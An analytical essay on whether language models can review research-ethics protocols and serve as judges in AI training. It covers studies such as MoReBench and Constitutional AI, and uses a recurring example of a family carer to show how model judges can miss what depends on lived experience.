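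A hospital could get much worse results from a tool with a reassuring name. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites a preliminary survey by Kwon and colleagues of 42 ChatGPT-based applications offering help with review board paperwork. Developers had trained only four for this, and one of those four on a single consent form. Only five of the 42 could describe what a review board does, which research it reviews and what consent normally requires.

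### Two ethicists and ten AI reports

Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025), in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, came closer to testing judgment. Their test case was a real proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about young girls and beauty products. Two ethicists reviewed it, one with more than ten years' experience in clinical trials and the other a philosophy professor who had served on ethics committees for more than five years. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times. The table shows how many reports raised each of the main issues.

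| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5) | Claude (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerability of the children | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Bias in data collection | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasons for not seeking consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Bias in choosing subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Whether the methods suit the question | 1 | 0 | 2 |
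| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of the AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this counts as research on human subjects | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every AI report raised all three issues that the ethicists agreed on. This is less impressive given that the instructions to both humans and models listed common categories to consider, including privacy, vulnerable groups and scientific validity. The two issues that only an ethicist raised were not on the list. One of them determines which rules apply, and the university's board had approved the study as exempt.

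The two ethicists are also a weak standard for comparison, since one raised five issues and the other ten, with only three in common. A model that differs from one ethicist may agree with another or have found an issue that both left out. Most of the reports, for example, raised data security, which neither ethicist mentioned.

Both models averaged 7.6 issues per report, and the most common number was eight. Hey and colleagues suspect that this reflects the usual length of a chatbot's answer more than the proposal's faults. They point out that a good review might find no problems. If a model finds about eight problems in every protocol, Joan will still have to work out which ones should stop a study.

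A model's agreement with a committee's verdict also settles little, because the two may have different reasons. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) examined reviews of scientific papers and concluded that models can match human ratings without sharing the concerns that people consider most important. None of the models reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers chosen for talks and those chosen for posters. In the carers' study, Joan and a model might both recommend changes, Joan because the nurse hands out the invitations and the model because the consent form omits a telephone number. Adding the number would resolve the model's objection, but Peter would still feel unable to refuse.

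### A model built for one committee

Porsdam Mann and colleagues think a general chatbot is the wrong tool because boards work under local rules and serve particular populations. They propose a six-step process for building a model for each board.

1. Collect the board's past applications, letters, minutes and policies, along with the relevant laws and research.
2. Choose an existing model, perhaps one that can run on the hospital's own computers to protect confidential files.
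3. Fine-tune it, which means training it further, first on research ethics in general and then on that board's own decisions.
4. Connect it to a searchable library so that it can look up current rules and earlier cases.
5. Test its reasoning and recommendations, partly by comparing them with the board's past decisions.
6. Audit it in use, and train it again on the cases where the board disagreed with it.

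The model would screen applications, draft a preliminary report, warn the board if it was about to contradict an earlier decision, and answer questions during meetings. People would make the difficult judgments and the final decisions. This could help because boards vary widely in how they treat similar studies, and many have no searchable record of their past decisions.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues also expect the training to reduce worries about AI's lack of empathy, because the model would learn from past examples of human empathy and judgment. But those examples may leave out the experience behind a judgment. A committee's letter might say "shorten the interview to forty minutes" without recording that one member had nursed her mother and knew how long a caregiver could safely leave a patient. The model might learn to ask for shorter interviews but not to recognize when forty minutes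 is still too long.

The model would also inherit the committee's mistakes. If nobody told Joan's committee about the carers who broke down after their interviews, its records would show the approval as a success. The sixth step has the same weakness, since it treats the board as right whenever the model and the board disagree. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that past decisions may contain biases and blind spots, and recommend audits and feedback from a range of people.

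They are too optimistic in saying that the board can simply add important local knowledge to the library if it is missing. Somebody has to notice the gap first, and a board that has never thought about the counselor's working hours will not add them.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect such models to have more difficulty with social research than with medical trials, because the risks of social research are more subjective. They call for pilot studies to test whether the models improve review at all. Researchers have since fine-tuned a model on 41,000 research ethics questions. *EthicAlly* (2025), which describes a prototype for the social sciences and humanities, warns that a model may read the same proposal slightly differently each time. It adds that little empirical research has examined the concerns about AI review, perhaps because committee members are reluctant even to consider the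 idea.

### Does GPT-4 have expertise in medical ethics?

An exchange in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* addressed the possession claim. Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, had a panel of experts evaluate GPT-4's responses to complex cases. The model could identify and explain difficult ethical issues but was weaker at capturing the depth of real dilemmas.

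Critics replied that nobody should credit such a model with expertise in medical ethics, given what expertise is and the limits on what a language model can know. They suggested using it more modestly, to search health records and scientific papers for evidence relevant to a case and to help students practice ethical reflection.

The first of these uses requires more understanding than the critics seem to allow. A search of Peter's father's records is useful only if it finds the relevant entries, and the model needs some grasp of the ethical problem to select a missed dose over an old knee operation. If it understands enough to choose the evidence, the critics need to explain why it can't also say something useful about the case.

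Their caution makes more sense where nobody can check the result. Joan needs only a minute to confirm a model's claim that a consent form lacks a telephone number, whether or not the model has any expertise. But she has to decide how far to trust its prediction that the interviews will not distress carers, and a panel's good opinion of its answers to written cases doesn't help her much with that.

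### How one model trains another

The chatbot company could also use a model instead of Joan to compare answers. Anthropic introduced this kind of training in *Constitutional AI* (2022). It works in four steps.

1. The chatbot writes two answers, A and B, to the same question.
2. A model judge reads both, together with a written principle, and indicates which answer fits the principle better.
3. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The fitting makes the scores predict the judge's choices as closely as possible through the formula P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).
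4. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers with a higher *r*, usually with a penalty for changing too far from the earlier version.

Suppose a woman caring for her dying father asks whether it is wicked to wish for his death. Answer A says that many exhausted carers have this wish and asks who could sit with her father tonight. Answer B says the feeling is understandable but that she should treasure the time they have left. If *r*(A) is 2 and *r*(B) is 1, the reward model predicts that the judge will prefer A 73% of the time. If the judge prefers answers like A 90% of the time, fitting the model to those judgments will widen the difference between the two scores to about 2.2.

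This is the Bradley–Terry formula that Kilov and colleagues used to compare models with the public, but here it compares individual answers. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

In the original version, Anthropic used 16 principles and picked one at random for each comparison. The AI judge decided only which answer was less harmful, while people still judged helpfulness. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a related method, in which a judge model with access to the company's safety policies scores answers during training. Both companies choose the principles and have a model apply them.

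### How well model judges grade moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, offers some of the best evidence on whether models apply such standards as people would. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios. A criterion might require an answer to recognize a particular person's interests, or to avoid recommending something illegal. Each has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential, and a second expert reviewed the criteria for each scenario.

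A model judge then checks a piece of reasoning against each criterion separately. To test the judges, two experts independently marked three models' responses to 100 scenarios. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers took one expert's marks as the standard and scored each judge out of 100, balancing the criteria it wrongly passed against those it wrongly failed. They reported each judge's score on the category of responses where it did worst.

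GPT-5 did best, with 77.5. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3 and cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5, so the researchers used the open model for the rest of the study. Two experts with a kappa of 0.75 would score about 88 against each other on the same measure if they passed criteria equally often. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because their scores are worst-case figures, but it suggests that a second philosopher was a better marker than any of them.

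Marking by criteria also favors long answers, because they have more chances to meet each one. *MoReBench* therefore includes a second score that penalizes length. A developer who trained a chatbot on the uncorrected score might teach it to send two pages to a carer who needs a short answer at three in the morning.

The criteria do seem to reward more than one conclusion. Two groups of experts wrote good arguments for opposite answers to 30 dilemmas, and the judge gave the two sets almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Good arguments by experts met surprisingly few of other experts' criteria. Either good answers still leave out much of what matters, or the criteria include things a good answer doesn't need.

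### When models write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, attribute some of the models' low scores to the criteria. They asked models to write their own criteria for 100 of the scenarios, as the philosophers had. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers had met only about 70% of them.

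This suggests that models can recognize most of what philosophers consider relevant, even if they leave some of it out of their answers. But the test may be too easy. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7%, more than Gemini did, although its ordinary answers scored only 54.1%. A long list of familiar considerations will probably include most of what a philosopher would write, whether or not its author could use them well.

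In the 100 cases where philosophers seemed to have added most, models still contributed more than twice as many unique criteria as the philosophers did. The philosophers more often mentioned effects on careers, institutions and relationships, while the models' criteria more often included practical steps and a distinction between fact and assumption. Humiliation or shame appeared 47 times in the models' lists and four times in the philosophers'. This may be surprising, because the philosophers have moral experience to draw on. Perhaps they took shame for granted, or perhaps the models' training text contained many confessions.

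Zhu and Lazar then examined the human criteria. Under the instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include and should not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria broke this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. Re-marking the old answers against the revised criteria raised the average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria were probably unfair. A few combined several requirements, or required an answer to be "suitable and humane" when the equivalent model criterion had only one requirement. But the instructions had told the philosophers to be specific to the case, and rewriting a criterion can remove the detail that made it useful. Suppose a former carer writes that a good answer should advise Peter to talk to his father in the morning, when his father is awake and the nurse is there. If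 this were shortened to "advises Peter to talk to his father", many more answers would pass, and the carer's advice about when to talk would be lost.

The revised test is also less useful to developers choosing a model. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2.

### An average that hides the carers

A judge that is accurate on average could still be bad at judging advice to carers. In an invented example, a company compares a model judge with experienced people on 1,000 pairs of answers. In 100 of those pairs, the better answer depends on something that people mostly learn by living through it.

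| | Ordinary comparisons | Comparisons that turn on lived experience | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Judge agrees with experienced people | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87%) |
| Judge disagrees | 90 | 40 | 130 |

The company might report 87%. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, that is a kappa of 0.74, almost the same as the 0.75 between the two philosophers, which Chiu and colleagues call excellent. For the hundred pairs that depend on experience, kappa is only 0.2, because the judge could have got half of them right by guessing.

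A company trying to raise the average would probably start with the ordinary comparisons, which account for 90 of the 130 disagreements, rather than the carers, who account for 40. If it raised agreement on ordinary comparisons to 95%, the overall figure would reach 91.5% with no improvement for anyone in Peter's position.

The effect on training depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. If its errors about carers are random, the reward model will still score the better answer higher, but only slightly. Agreement of 60% produces a reward difference of about 0.4, compared with 2.2 at 90%, so the chatbot would learn much less from these comparisons than from the others.

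Consistent errors are worse. Suppose the judge chooses badly whenever the better answer accepts a wish that sounds shameful. The reward model will learn this preference as readily as any other, and training will push the chatbot to reproach carers gently, because those answers score higher. The original 87% would also be out of date, because the company measured it on answers written before this training.

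The obvious precaution is to report the two groups separately and test the judge again on the trained chatbot's answers. The test would have to be large, because 100 questions from ordinary users would include only about ten of the difficult kind. Someone would also have to identify which comparisons depend on experience, and people who have that experience may be best able to do so.

### Borrowing experience through criteria

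A company could ask former carers to write the criteria. The criteria might require an answer to treat a carer's wish for the end as common, ask when she last slept, and suggest a step she could take that night. A model judging answers by these criteria would not have to infer what carers know. This may be the best argument for using a model without moral experience, because a few dozen people could improve millions of judgments.

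Collins's account of tacit knowledge suggests the objection that a criterion does not include instructions for applying it, and any such instructions would need interpreting too. Suppose one criterion forbids reproach, and the chatbot answers, "You must be exhausted, but he needs you now more than ever." A judge might count this as sympathy, while a woman who has been up since two might hear that she is failing him. The carers could add this sentence to the criteria as an example, but the chatbot would soon produce another reproach that nobody had thought of.

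The results of *MoReBench* suggest that the objection is partly right. The two philosophers agreed less than almost perfectly, so the written criteria left some room for interpretation. But the judges came too close to the philosophers for applying the criteria to depend entirely on a kind of knowledge that models lack. These results do not test criteria written by carers. The philosophers wrote their criteria from training in ethics, and a judge that follows those criteria relies on that training.

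An experimenter could ask former carers and equally fluent hospice chaplains to write separate criteria for judging answers to the same questions. The same model would judge the answers with each set. Some months after receiving the advice, a different group of carers would report which answers had helped. If the model judged better with the former carers' criteria, it would have gained something from their experience. If the former carers still judged better than the model did with their criteria, the difference would show how much they had been unable to write down.

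Criteria should help a model acting as a judge more than they help a reviewer or an adviser, because the judge can check two finished answers against them. A reviewer can use criteria to find what a protocol omits, but may need to call the ward to learn who will hand out the invitations. An adviser can bring a list of good questions to the conversation, but still has to notice when Peter's reply to the third makes the fourth pointless.

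### When judge and judged share a mistake

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a human reviewer and a model each miss one flaw in five. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about one flaw in 25, but if they always miss the same flaws, the second reviewer won't catch anything the first one missed.

*Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* gives some reason to worry about using several models as a panel of ethics reviewers. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered 1,248 questions on medical ethics, and 12 physicians answered a tenth of them. The physicians agreed with each other 55.9% of the time and with the models 57.9% of the time, so by that measure a model looked as good as another doctor. But the models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time. Three models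 would therefore disagree with each other much less than three doctors would, and a hospital that wanted several opinions would get something closer to one.

The models may have agreed because they were right, and they also wrote the questions themselves. Newer models may behave differently. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so we can't assume a second model's approval is independent without testing whether it is.

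Kusterbeck (2025) reports in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* that review boards are receiving protocols partly written by AI tools. Thomas Harter, who chairs one such board, says its members now ask "Who wrote this?" They noticed because the documents did not follow the usual format, a clue that will disappear as the tools improve. If a model drafts the carers' study without addressing who issues the invitations, a similar model reviewing the draft may miss the omission.

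A model isn't always lenient when it judges its own answers. In Zhu and Lazar's study, GPT-oss-120b gave its own answers 70.2, slightly below the other models' average of 70.9. On the rewritten criteria, it gave itself 84.5, while the others averaged 89.3. Detailed criteria may have left it little room to reward its own style, but they would not have helped it account for a consideration that both it and the people who wrote the criteria had missed.

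### Who answers for the verdict

Porsdam Mann and colleagues leave the final decision to people, so a hospital that adopted their system would still have a committee accountable for each decision. But they warn that committee members might defer to a model whose reasoning looks thorough, and gradually lose the habit of thinking protocols through for themselves. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports a further concern that commercial review boards might put efficiency first.

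To keep the members thinking, the hospital could have them write down their own concerns before they see the model's report. It could then see what the members and the model had each missed. This would take longer than letting the model go first, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using the model.

When a model is the judge, there may be no human decision to protect, because training uses its verdicts without anyone reading most of them. Whoever chose the judge, approved its criteria and decided to train on the results should answer for those verdicts, as Barish had to answer for his decision about LIGO.

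A company could name that person and record which comparisons each criterion influenced. If a carer complained that the chatbot had reproached her, the company could look for the criterion that had rewarded such answers and ask former carers to rewrite it. It would also have to correct the training, because by then the chatbot would have learned to give the same reproach to everyone who asked.
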